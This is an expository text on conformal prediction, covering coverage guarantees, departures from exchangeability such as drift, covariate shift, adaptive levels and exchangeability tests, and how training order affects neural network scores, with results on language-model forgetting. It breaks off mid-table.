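A permutation test computes a number T from the whole sequence, recomputes it for every possible order of the same examples, and reports the share of orders in which T is at least as large as in the observed one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this share is a valid p-value for any function T, as long as the data are exchangeable. T could be the loss on the last example of a network trained on the sequence in the given order. Each order would then need its own training run, and ten examples have 3,628,800 orders. A random sample of M orders also gives a valid p-value, provided the observed order is counted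 as one more, making M + 1 in total.

With a symmetric score, this test requires comparing only n + 1 scores instead of (n + 1)! sequences, because T depends only on which example comes last. Each of the n + 1 examples comes last in exactly n! of the orders, so the share of orders equals the share of examples, which is the conformal p-value.

### An average over data sets

Coverage is an average over training sets as well as new examples, so a user who keeps using one training set isn't guaranteed an error rate of at most ε on future examples.

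Suppose the weights of the baker's loaves are independent draws without ties, and the baker calls a new loaf too heavy if it outweighs all of the first nineteen. Averaged over all possible samples of nineteen, the probability of a false alarm is exactly 1/20. But the baker might have happened to weigh nineteen rather light loaves, so that one loaf in ten is heavier than all of them. Every later loaf compared with these nineteen then has a 10% chance of a false alarm. The chance of a sample this bad or worse is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. Other samples offset this with false alarm rates well below 5%.

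The guarantee applies to the overall error rate, not separately to each kind of input or label. Shafer and Vovk applied the nearest-neighbour ratio to 9,298 postal digits in random order at ε = 0.05. The overall error rate was about 5%, but it was over 11% for images of the digit 5, which is easy to confuse with other digits, and lower for easier digits. Shafer and Vovk reduced the rate for 5s to about 5% by ranking each example only among examples with the same label. As a result, more of the prediction sets for these images contained several labels.

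If training uses random numbers, the average can run over them as well, in which case there is no promise for any particular seed.

Seeing the prediction set can also change the odds that it contains the true label. Shafer and Vovk point out that offering odds of 19 to 1 on a 95% set is safe before any data arrive but may be foolish once the set is known, most obviously if it is empty. They regard this as a limitation that conformal prediction shares with the confidence intervals Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1937, where the 95% also applies to the procedure and not to the particular interval it produced.

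The guarantee is stronger than an average over all data sets, because the counting argument works for every bag of n + 1 examples and averages only over which example came last. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove more generally that exchangeable variables remain exchangeable given the value of any symmetric function of them. For example, the error rate is still at most ε among data sets in which exactly 700 of the n + 1 images show a 5. This is of little help in practice, because the count includes the true label of the new image, which the user doesn't know.

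### Predicting one example after another

Shafer and Vovk present conformal prediction mainly as an online method. The program predicts the label of an input, learns the true label, adds the example to the training data and goes on to the next input. If the program breaks ties randomly, using a fresh random τ at each step, the errors are independent of one another and each has probability exactly ε, even though successive predictions share almost all their training data.

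The proof works backwards from the last prediction to the first. Suppose the n-th example is predicted from the n − 1 before it, and someone reveals the bag of the first n examples and all the later examples in order. Under exchangeability, each example in the bag is still equally likely to be the n-th, so the probability of an error at step n is still exactly ε. The revealed information and the later values of τ determine which later predictions are errors, because those predictions depend on the first n examples only through their bag. Knowing the later errors therefore doesn't change the probability of an error at step n. Repeating this argument for each step shows that all the errors are independent.

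The symmetry of the score also matters here because, if the score depended on the order of training, a later error could carry information about how the first n examples were arranged, and therefore about whether step n was an error.

Because the errors are independent, the observed error rate converges as it would for tosses of a biased coin. In 1,000 online predictions at ε = 0.05, the expected number of errors is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. Without smoothing, the long-run error rate is at most 5%. In an online, unsmoothed experiment with the postal digits, Shafer and Vovk counted 470 errors in 9,298 predictions, or 5.1%. The rate was higher when they kept the digits in the file's original order, which is not exchangeable.

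A baker who judges every loaf by the same nineteen loaves has no such assurance, because one unlucky sample affects all the later judgements, but a baker who adds each loaf to the sample before judging the next one does. To get the same assurance with a network, we would have to retrain it after every new label as well as for each candidate label.

In 1935, R. A. Fisher published an interval for predicting the next draw from a normal distribution, and many textbooks include versions of it for linear regression. Shafer and Vovk show that this interval's errors are also independent when it is used online, and report that no one had noted this before their work.

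### Exchangeability compared with independent draws

Some p-values are valid for independent draws but not for all exchangeable data. A user willing to assume independent draws could use these p-values, so how much does that user give up by using conformal prediction instead?

Assuming only exchangeability, rather than independent draws, can make a label harder to reject. Suppose all nineteen training examples have the label 0, the inputs carry no information, and the candidate label is 1. Under exchangeability, a single 1 among twenty labels is equally likely to be in any position, so it comes last with probability 1/20, and no valid p-value based on this event can be below 0.05. Under independent draws, the probability of nineteen 0s followed by a 1 is q(1 − q)¹⁹, where q is the chance of a 1. This probability is at most about 0.019, reached at q = 1/20, so a user who assumes independent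 draws can reject the label 1 at the 2% level.

The difference comes from the bag. Exchangeability places no restriction on what the bag contains, but under independent draws a bag with exactly one 1 in twenty has a probability of at most 0.38. Vovk uses this example in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* and proves that the bag accounts for the whole difference. Any e-value against independent draws is a product of an e-value against exchangeability and an e-value based on the bag alone. For large n, the evidence gained from the bag in this example approaches a factor of e, about 2.72.

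Vovk's main theorem in that paper limits the loss for classification with K possible labels. Let P(y) be the p-value of a false label y under any method that is valid for independent draws. For every δ between 0 and 1, there is a conformal predictor whose p-value P′(y) satisfies

$$P'(y) \le \frac{e}{\delta}\,(K-1)^2\, G^2\, P(y)^{1-\delta} ,$$

where G is an e-value computed from the true data. Its average is at most 1 under independent draws, so it is rarely large. With two labels, G = 1 and δ = 0.1, a p-value of one in a million becomes at most about 0.0001. With ten labels, it becomes at most about 0.009. At ordinary levels the bound is too loose to be useful. For two labels and a p-value of 0.01, even the best choice of δ gives only 0.34. The theorem therefore shows that conformal prediction can also reject the labels that other methods reject overwhelmingly, but it leaves room for a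 noticeable difference at the 1% or 5% level.

The factor (K − 1)² makes the bound weak when there are many labels, and Vovk shows that some dependence on the number of labels is unavoidable if the comparison has to hold for each false label separately. *Set and functional prediction* instead compares averages over labels, which works for any number of labels and also for numerical labels. Widening the assumption from independent draws to exchangeability reduces the e-values by a factor of at most e on average, and the bound fails for any smaller constant. Ignoring the order of the training examples does not reduce them by any constant factor on average.

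That last step matters because p-values can be valid under exchangeability and still depend on the training order, as they do in the permutation test. Vovk calls methods that produce such p-values weak conformal predictors. Shafer and Vovk see sensible reasons for using order, such as convenience or a wish to exploit possible departures from exchangeability. But they prove that a method that ignores order and relies on exchangeability alone can't improve on conformal prediction if its sets are valid and never grow when ε increases. Shuffling a fixed bag of examples gives exchangeable data, so if each example takes a turn as the new one, the method can reject at most a share ε of them. The proof then scores each example's strangeness by the highest confidence at which the method rejects it. The conformal predictor that uses this score rejects everything the original method rejects, so its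 prediction sets are never larger.

Vovk describes the remaining advantage of independent draws as "not huge" and leaves open whether anyone can use it to make better predictions.

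## When the data are not exchangeable

The 470 errors that Shafer and Vovk counted in 9,298 postal digits came from a run in random order. They also ran the same 95% predictor, with the same nearest-neighbour score, in the order of the file. This time it made 551 errors, and most of the extra ones came near the end:

| Digits | Errors in file order | Errors in random order |
|---|---|---|
| First 7,291 | 382 (5.2%) | 368 (5.0%) |
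| Last 2,007 | 169 (8.4%) | 102 (5.1%) |
| All 9,298 | 551 (5.9%) | 470 (5.1%) |

Bad luck can't explain the 169 errors. With a 5% chance of error on each of the last 2,007 digits, we would expect about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10.

The file has two parts, which researchers usually treat as a training set and a test set, and Shafer and Vovk note that these parts differ systematically. When the predictor processes the digits in file order, it ranks each late digit among examples that come mostly from the first part. Late digits tend to differ from those examples, so their true labels get low p-values too often. Shuffling mixes the two parts, which makes every rank equally likely again. The score was symmetric in both runs, so the problem is in the data. Shuffling can't solve it in practice, because future inputs aren't available to mix into the training data.

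Most of the extra errors on the late digits were empty sets, which could not mislead anyone because they contain no label. In the original order, 142 of the 169 errors on these digits were empty sets, compared with 81 of 102 in random order. Wrong single-label predictions on these digits rose only from 21 in random order to 27 in the original order. Over the whole file, the original order produced fewer wrong single-label predictions, 129 compared with 181.

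### Electricity in Australia

When the data drift over time, the loss of coverage can last longer. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) used electricity prices and demand in New South Wales and Victoria from 1996 to 1999 to predict how much electricity the two states transferred between them at 3,444 points in time. They fitted a least-squares line and aimed for 90% coverage. As a control, they repeated the experiment on a random permutation of the same data.

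| Method | Coverage, original order | Average interval width, original order | Coverage, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conformal prediction | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
| With more weight on recent residuals | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
| With more weight on recent examples in the fit as well | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

The transfers were noisier in the middle of the period than at the beginning. Residuals from the calm early months therefore made the later intervals too narrow, and the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell below its target for a long stretch. The second method still fits an ordinary least-squares line, but in the p-value an example k steps old counts 0.99ᵏ as much as the new one. The third method keeps this weighting and also fits the line mainly to recent data, which gives better predictions and so narrower intervals. Its fit depends on the order of the examples,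 so it needs a random swap to keep its guarantee.

### A bound on the lost coverage

Barber and colleagues also proved how much coverage a departure from exchangeability can cost. Give each training example a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and give the new example the weight 1. The p-value of a candidate label then becomes a share of the total weight instead of a share of the examples:

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \sum_{i \le n,\; \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{n+1}} w_i}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i} .$$

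If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

The bound uses the total variation distance d_TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For one toss of a coin with 50% heads and one toss of a coin with 60% heads, the distance is 0.1. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no possible outcome in common. Write Z for the whole sequence of n + 1 examples, including the new one with its true label, and Zⁱ for the same sequence after the new example and example i have changed places. Then

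$$\text{coverage lost} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i} .$$

The proof extends the rank-counting argument to weighted examples. An example is now extreme if the examples at least as strange as it, including itself, hold at most a share ε of the total weight. As before, all the extreme examples together also hold at most a share ε. The prediction set misses the true label exactly when the new example is extreme.

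We now choose one of the n + 1 positions at random, with probability equal to its share of the weight, and swap the new example with the one in that position. If the score is symmetric, every example keeps its score. The new example takes over a weight of at most 1, so if it was extreme before the swap, it still is. The probability of an error is therefore at most the probability that the chosen position holds an extreme example after the swap. If swapping did not change the distribution of the sequence, this probability would be the average share of weight held by extreme examples, which is at most ε. A swap with position i can raise it by at most d_TV(Z, Zⁱ), and averaging these increases over the positions gives the bound.

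When the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero, so fixed weights do not reduce coverage. However, the user must choose the weights without looking at the data. The bound also holds if we replace the examples in Z and Zⁱ by their scores, which can make the bound much smaller. For example, differences between two collections of images do not affect this version of the bound if they do not affect the scores.

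Conformal prediction can lose little coverage even when a sequence is far from exchangeable. Suppose the labels are independent and equal 1 with probability 0.51 at even positions and 0.49 at odd ones, and all inputs come from one distribution. In a long enough sequence, a statistician could detect the alternation with near certainty. The total variation distance between the distributions of any two examples is still at most 0.02. For independent examples, d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between example i and the new one, because the swap changes two positions. With equal weights, the coverage loss is therefore at most 4 percentage points.

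### The price of discounting old data

Take 100 independent training examples from a slowly drifting source. The most recent one has a distance of 0.001 from the new example, the one before it 0.002, and so on up to 0.100 for the oldest. With equal weights, the bound is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.001 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100)}{101} = \frac{10.1}{101} = 0.10 ,$$

so a 90% prediction set might have a coverage of only 80%. If an example that is k steps old gets the weight 0.9ᵏ instead, the old, distant examples hardly count, and the bound falls to about 0.018.

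The price is a higher floor under the p-values, which equals the new example's share of the total weight. With equal weights, that share is 1/101. With weights of 0.9ᵏ, the training examples have a total weight of just under 9, and the new example holds slightly more than a tenth of the total. No label can then have a p-value of 0.1 or less. At a target of 90% or more, the prediction set contains every possible label, which for a numerical label means an interval of infinite length. Less drastic weights give a compromise:

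| Weight of an example k steps old | Bound on the coverage lost | Lowest possible p-value | Highest target with a finite interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 99.0% |
| 0.99ᵏ | 0.083 | 0.016 | 98.4% |
| 0.95ᵏ | 0.037 | 0.050 | just under 95% |
| 0.9ᵏ | 0.018 | 0.100 | just under 90% |

More data from the same source would not remove this conflict. In a long sequence with weights of ρᵏ, the lowest possible p-value is about 1 − ρ and the bound for a drift of δ per step is about 2δ/(1 − ρ), so halving the bound doubles the lowest possible p-value.

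If the source changed suddenly k steps ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρᵏ, however large the change was. With ρ = 0.9, this bound is about 4% after 30 examples. Just after the change, it is almost uninformative.

Users don't normally know the distances, so they can't calculate the bound for their own data. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of the departure, such as knowing that the drift is gradual, is enough to choose sensible weights. The weights don't have to depend on time. In an experiment on the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers predicted the change in Democratic votes in 1,957 counties from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone, and gave more weight to counties whose populations had been similar in 2016. Coverage rose from 74.3% to 82.0%, or 84.0% with a weighted fit, still below the 90% target. This shortfall is consistent with the bound,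 which only limits how much coverage can be lost.

### Reweighting for a known shift in the inputs

Full coverage is possible if the user knows how the new data differ from the old. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs has changed but the probability of each label given the input has not. For instance, a hospital's patients might become older while patients of a given age have the same risks as before. The method also needs the likelihood ratio r(x), which is how many times more common the input x is among the new data than among the old.

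Under covariate shift, the n + 1 examples in the bag are no longer equally likely to be the new one. The probability that example i is the new one is proportional to r(xᵢ), so the p-value has to use these probabilities as weights:

$$p(y) = \frac{r(x_{n+1}) + \sum_{i \le n,\; \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{n+1}} r(x_i)}{r(x_{n+1}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i)} .$$

If 80% of the training patients were young and half of the new ones are, then r is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a young patient and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for an old one. Among 100 training examples with 80 young patients, each group then has a total weight of 50, as in the new population. The guarantee is exact again, but the p-values rely on fewer examples. A common formula for the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 64 instead of 100.

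Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using a linear model and a target coverage of 90%. They created a shift by drawing test examples with unequal probabilities, so they knew the true ratio. Over 5,000 random divisions of the data, average coverage was 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. Coverage then varied more across divisions, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation.

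The ratio is rarely known, but the user can estimate it by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. This requires many new inputs but none of their labels. If the classifier gives an input probability q of being new, then q/(1 − q) is proportional to the ratio, and a constant factor does not change the p-values. In the wing experiment, estimated ratios gave 91.0% coverage, though the inputs had only five dimensions. One of the two classifiers used, a random forest, sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers restricted its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

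The ratio is much harder to estimate for images and other high-dimensional inputs, for which people usually choose neural networks. If the whole shift comes from one simple variable, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using the ratio for that variable alone. For example, the ratio for ancestry is sufficient if only the mix of patients' ancestries has changed and people of the same ancestry have the same distribution of genetic data as before. A bad estimate can also do harm. Barber and colleagues point out that weights based on this ratio have no guarantee even if the data were exchangeable, whereas fixed weights do have one in that case.

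Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same strategy to label shift, in which the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label does not. For example, an epidemic may make a disease more common without changing its symptoms. Under label shift, the weights are ratios of label frequencies, which are easier to estimate when there are only a few labels.

### Adjusting the level after each prediction

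If the true label becomes known after every prediction, the user can correct the error rate without knowing anything about the shift. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaces the fixed significance level ε by a level εₜ that changes with each step t:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma\,(\varepsilon - \text{err}_t) ,$$

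where errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. An error lowers the level, which makes the next set larger. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, an error lowers the level by 0.0045 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.0005. The level therefore stays the same on balance if one prediction in ten is wrong.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data at all. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every label, so the next prediction is correct and the level rises. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction is wrong and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates shows that the total change in the level is γ times the difference between the expected number of errors, Tε, and the actual number. Since the level can't move far,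 that difference can't be large either:

$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \varepsilon \right| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\varepsilon_1,\, 1-\varepsilon_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma} .$$

With the values above and a starting level of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 10,000 predictions, the error rate is certain to be within 1.8 percentage points of 10%, but after 1,000 it could still be as high as 28%. A larger step size tightens the bound and makes the method react faster to a shift, but it also makes the sets alternate between too large and too small.

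Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of twelve stocks with a standard financial model and 90% target coverage. They show four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed. For one of these, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage collapsed during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over any two years stayed about as close to 90% as it would if errors were independent and each had a 10% probability.

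The guarantee covers only the average over time, and we can infer little about the predictor from it. In *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) point out that the proof uses no property of conformal prediction. It requires only that the predictor output all labels at levels of 0 or less and none at levels of 1 or more. Between those levels, its prediction sets could even be random. In their experiments on data known not to be exchangeable, simpler predictors with adaptive levels produced sets about as large as those of conformal predictors, with less computation. Without exchangeability, a symmetric score and a valid p-value may be of little benefit to the user.

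Old residuals may come from an outdated model, and lowering the level does not update them. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that recomputes all of them whenever new data arrive, while keeping the long-run guarantee. For kernel ridge regression, which fits curves by solving linear equations, an algebraic shortcut reduces the computation per step from order n⁴ to n². The shortcut does not work for neural networks, which would need retraining.

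### Betting against exchangeability

Users can also test whether their data are exchangeable. In online prediction with random tie-breaking, exchangeability makes the p-values of the true labels independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Evidence that the p-values are dependent or not uniform is therefore evidence against exchangeability.

The test is a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each p-value, chooses a function f that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The p-value p then multiplies the capital by f(p). If the p-values are uniform, the game is fair, and no strategy gains on average. A gambler who expects low p-values might choose f(p) = 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.05 then multiplies the capital by 1.45, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would raise the capital from 1 to about 125.

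Ville's inequality (1939) states that the capital in a fair game of this kind has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c times its starting value. A user who raises an alarm when the capital has grown 100-fold therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reports such a test on the postal digits, with the nearest-neighbour score. The capital grew to 4.71 × 10¹⁸ with the digits in file order and fell to 0.0142 with them in random order.

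Vovk judged that after about 2,400 digits the capital was already large enough to justify retraining a classifier. Yet the error rate in Shafer and Vovk's experiment was close to 5% over the first 7,291 digits. An alarm shows that the data are not exchangeable but doesn't measure the loss of coverage, which may be very small.

The fall to 0.0142 can delay detection. On exchangeable data the gambler usually loses, and if a change comes late, winning the losses back may take a long time. The CUSUM procedure avoids this by comparing the current capital with its lowest earlier value since the last alarm. It reacts faster but has a weaker guarantee. With a threshold of 100, the average time until the first false alarm is at least 100 examples, so false alarms are to be expected over a long period.

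The choice of bets also affects what the test can detect. Straight-line functions such as 1.5 − p work only if the p-values are too low or too high on average. If some new examples are stranger than before and others more ordinary, the p-values may gather near 0 and 1 while their average stays at 0.5. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) adds curved functions built from Legendre polynomials. One of these, 6p² − 6p + 1, equals 1 at both ends of the interval and −0.5 in the middle, so adding a multiple of it to 1 gives a bet on p-values near the ends. Combining several polynomials multiplies the number of bets to track, and the paper gives an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of polynomials.

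An ordinary test also raises alarms about harmless shifts. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its patients become younger. If young patients' risk is easy to predict and the model already predicts it well, there is no reason to retrain it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore bets against p-values reweighted for the shift in the inputs. A second test monitors only the inputs and determines when the reweighting starts. If the main test raises an alarm when the second has found no shift, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. If it raises an alarm despite the reweighting, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for weights to help. *WATCH* reports better results than existing monitoring methods on real data. Prinster, Han and colleagues later corrected the theory by adding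 a necessary assumption.

None of these tests requires retraining a network for each example. *Exchangeability Tests*, in the documentation of the Python conformal prediction library MAPIE, describes training a model on one part of the data and then testing the strangeness scores of the rest, which works for images as well as tables. For a fixed data set, a permutation test can, for example, measure the difference in average score between the first and second halves and compare it with the differences after many random shuffles. The documentation warns that no single test can detect every departure from exchangeability, and recommends combining several. It also describes monitoring the error rate directly to answer the more practical question of whether the predictions have become worse. This requires labels for only a sample of the new data, and they can arrive late.

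An alarm can also come from the score rather than the data, because the tests assume that the score is symmetric. Fast programs for the nearest-neighbour score assume that the distance between two images is the same in both directions. Vovk found that a program for the tangent distance, a measure designed for handwritten digits, gave different distances in the two directions, which would have made the test invalid. He fixed this by averaging the two distances.

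## When the score depends on the order of training

Full conformal prediction can give invalid p-values even on exchangeable data if the new example always has the same place in the training order. A network trained in batches fits the examples at some places better than those at others, and this changes their scores.

*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) correctly states that coverage requires only exchangeable scores. But for networks trained by stochastic gradients, like those in the paper, exchangeable examples do not guarantee exchangeable scores. When a score depends on the order of the examples, the same bag of examples can produce several different bags of scores, as Prinster, Stanton and colleagues point out in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024).

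### A model that predicts the last label

Suppose three labels are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so there are no ties. A model ignores the inputs and predicts the last label it was trained on. The strangeness score is a label's distance from that prediction. Single-fit scoring trains the model on all three labels, including the new one.

If the model trains on the new label last, it predicts exactly that label, so that label's score is zero. The other scores are higher, so the p-value is always 1. Such a p-value is valid but useless, because every wrong candidate label also gets a p-value of 1.

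If the new label comes first, an old label comes last and has a score of zero. The new label and the other old label are equally likely to be farther from that last label. The p-value is 1/3 if the new label is farther and 2/3 if it is nearer, so the user rejects the true label half the time at a significance level of 1/3 and always at a level of 2/3.

The table shows all six possible orders of the labels 1, 2 and 6 when the new label comes first:

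| New label (first) | Second label | Last label | Score of the new label | Score of the second label | Conformal p-value | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The permutation p-value in the last column is the share of the six orders in which the first label has at least the observed score. It takes the values 1/3, 2/3 and 1 equally often, so it is valid. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas conclude from such tests that symmetry is only a computational shortcut (*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, 2026). The failure in the table comes from using this shortcut with a score that isn't symmetric.

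If the new label is equally likely to come first, second or third, the ordinary conformal p-value is valid again. The new label comes last with probability 1/3, and the p-value is then 1. Otherwise, the p-value is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, so each of the three values has probability 1/3.

### When the model memorises some of the examples

The same calculation works for larger data sets. Suppose a model memorises m of the n + 1 examples, so their scores are zero. Which examples it memorises depends only on their places in the training order, and the new example is never in one of those places. The other n + 1 − m examples, including the new one, have distinct positive scores, and the model treats them all alike.

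The new example is then equally likely to have any rank among these n + 1 − m examples, and all the memorised ones rank below it. Its p-value is therefore at or below k/(n + 1) with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{k}{n+1-m}\right) .$$

With a valid p-value, the error rate would be at most k/(n + 1). With 100 examples and a 5% level, k is 5. If the model memorises 50 examples, the error rate is 5/50, or 10%. With 90 memorised examples it is 50%, and with 95 it is 100%. The example with three labels has n = 2 and m = 1.

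The direction of the error depends on whether the training order makes the model fit the new example better or worse than most of the others. If the fit is worse, the true label gets low p-values too often, and the prediction sets are too small to reach their promised coverage. If the fit is better, the p-values are too high. The sets still reach the promised coverage, but they are larger than necessary because the model also fits wrong candidate labels closely.

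### Leave-one-out scoring

Leave-one-out scoring avoids this problem with memorisation, because no model scores an example it trained on, but order can still matter. Suppose the model always predicts the first label in its training data, and the program puts the new label last among all n + 1. Scoring then compares every label except the first with the first label. It compares the first label with the second, because the model that scores the first example trains without it.

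The new label gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), when it is farther from the first label than all n − 1 remaining old labels. The new label and those n − 1 old labels are equally likely to be the farthest, so the probability is 1/n, which is above the limit of 1/(n + 1). With two old labels, the error rate at the lowest level is 1/2 instead of 1/3. With 99 old labels, it is 1.01% instead of 1%, and at the 5% level it is 5.01%, so for this model the violation soon becomes too small to matter.

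A model that predicts the last label has the opposite effect and makes the p-value too large. The new label gets the same score as the old label just before it, so the p-value is at least 2/(n + 1) and falls below any level α with probability less than α.

For some models, however, the violation does not shrink. Suppose all labels lie between 0 and 1, and the model predicts 0 if the last label in its training data is above the median of that data and 1,000,000 otherwise. The program again puts the new label last. If the new label is in the upper half and the old label just before it is in the lower half, the model predicts 0 for every old example and 1,000,000 for the new one. Every old label then has a score of at most 1, while the new one has a score of almost a million, so the p-value is 1/(n + 1). This happens about a quarter of the time, no matter how many examples there are. Real networks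 are not this erratic, but leave-one-out scoring alone does not rule out such cases.

### How a program fixes the place of the new example

Papers usually write the extended data set as Z₁, …, Zₙ followed by the new input with its candidate label. A program that follows this order stores the new example last. If it also forms batches in the stored order, the new example is in the last batch of every epoch.

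Suppose there are 1,280 old training examples and the batch size is 128. They fill exactly ten batches, so the new example forms an eleventh batch on its own. The new example determines a whole training step, while each old example contributes 1/128 of one. The network then fits the new example unusually well, and the prediction sets tend to be too wide.

Many training programs have an option to drop an incomplete last batch so that all steps use the same number of examples. Here this option would drop the new example in every epoch, so the network would train on every example except the new one. If the network memorised all the old examples, m would equal n and the p-value of the true label would always be 1/1,281. The user would then reject the true label at any ordinary significance level.

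The failure can also be less obvious, with no error message and a network that still classifies new digits accurately. With the 7,291 postal digits and one new image, training in batches of 128 leaves out the last 124 examples, including the new image. If the network memorised all the others, the new image would rank only among those 124. At a significance level of 1%, the error rate would be 72/124, or 58%.

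The order of training can matter more when the network makes only one pass through the data. An example's position then determines how many later steps can overwrite what the network learned from it. Over many epochs, the network trains on every example repeatedly, so the order within the last epoch probably matters most. Large language models usually train on most of their data only once or a few times.

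Shuffling with a fixed seed may move the appended example from the end of the training order, but always to the same place, because batch training picks examples by their index, as Sornwanee points out in *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (2026). If every step uses the entire data set and the starting weights are fixed, the order does not matter.

Some models use the order of the training data deliberately. Barber and colleagues list regressions that give more weight to recent examples, models that discard everything before the latest detected change, and models that predict each label partly from the previous label. Shuffling the data would restore symmetry but remove the information these models rely on, which could make them very inaccurate.

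### Decaying learning rates

If the network fits the most recent example best, training on the new example last makes the prediction sets too wide. However, most training runs reduce the learning rate towards the end, which can make the sets too narrow instead.

A network with a single weight shows why. Let its weight move a fraction ηᵢ of the way towards the i-th label at step i. The share of the final weight that comes from label i is then

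$$c_i = \eta_i\,(1-\eta_{i+1})(1-\eta_{i+2})\cdots(1-\eta_n) .$$

The first factor is the size of the step, and the other factors measure how much of it survives the later steps. For five labels, three learning-rate schedules give these shares:

| Step | Constant rate of 0.5 | Rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | Rates 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
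| 3 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The constant rate gives the last label the most influence. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on make the final weight the ordinary average of the labels, which does not depend on their order. A rate that falls steadily to zero gives the third label the most influence and the last label none.

Suppose the labels are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weight starts at 0. With the constant rate, the average squared distance between a label and the final weight is 0.33 for the last label and 1.27 for the first, so the score makes a new label trained on last look too ordinary. With the rate that falls to zero, the average is 1.25 for the last label and 0.61 for the third, so a new label trained on last looks too strange.

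Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found a similar pattern in language models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. They measured each finished model's loss on every batch it had trained on, in the original order. All the batches were random samples from the same source, so position was the only systematic difference between them. The loss on early batches was about as high as on text the model had never seen. It fell for later batches, and in runs where the learning rate decayed to zero, it rose again for the last ones. In runs where the rate dropped suddenly to 1% of its maximum after 70% of the steps, the loss was lowest on batches from before the drop.

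AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and the final weights are a weighted sum of all the updates. The coefficients have the same form as cᵢ, with ηᵢ multiplied by the strength of the shrinkage. These coefficients alone gave too much importance to early batches, because an old update becomes less useful as the rest of the network changes. After correcting for this, Bergsma and colleagues predicted the shapes of the measured curves with a correlation of about 0.98.

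They use the same theory to explain a result from Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta. Finishing the training with school mathematics problems clearly helped the version with 8 billion weights but not the one with 405 billion. The larger model's final phase lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate already close to zero, so the model retained almost nothing from it. A new example appended at the end of training would likewise have almost no effect on the model, even though it would formally be part of the training data.

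### Measured forgetting in networks

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how long the effect of a single document lasts. They repeated a published training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, but replaced a small part of the text with 7,814 documents of their own. The published model had trained on the same data in the same order without these documents, so it served as a control. They chose each inserted document from a pair of similar ones by a coin flip and kept the other out of training.

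For documents that the model saw once, training raised the log-likelihood by an average of 0.022 per token, in natural-logarithm units. The size of the initial effect and its survival depended strongly on when the model saw the document:

| Place in the 23,852 training steps | Largest measured gain per token | Share left at the end | Gain left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
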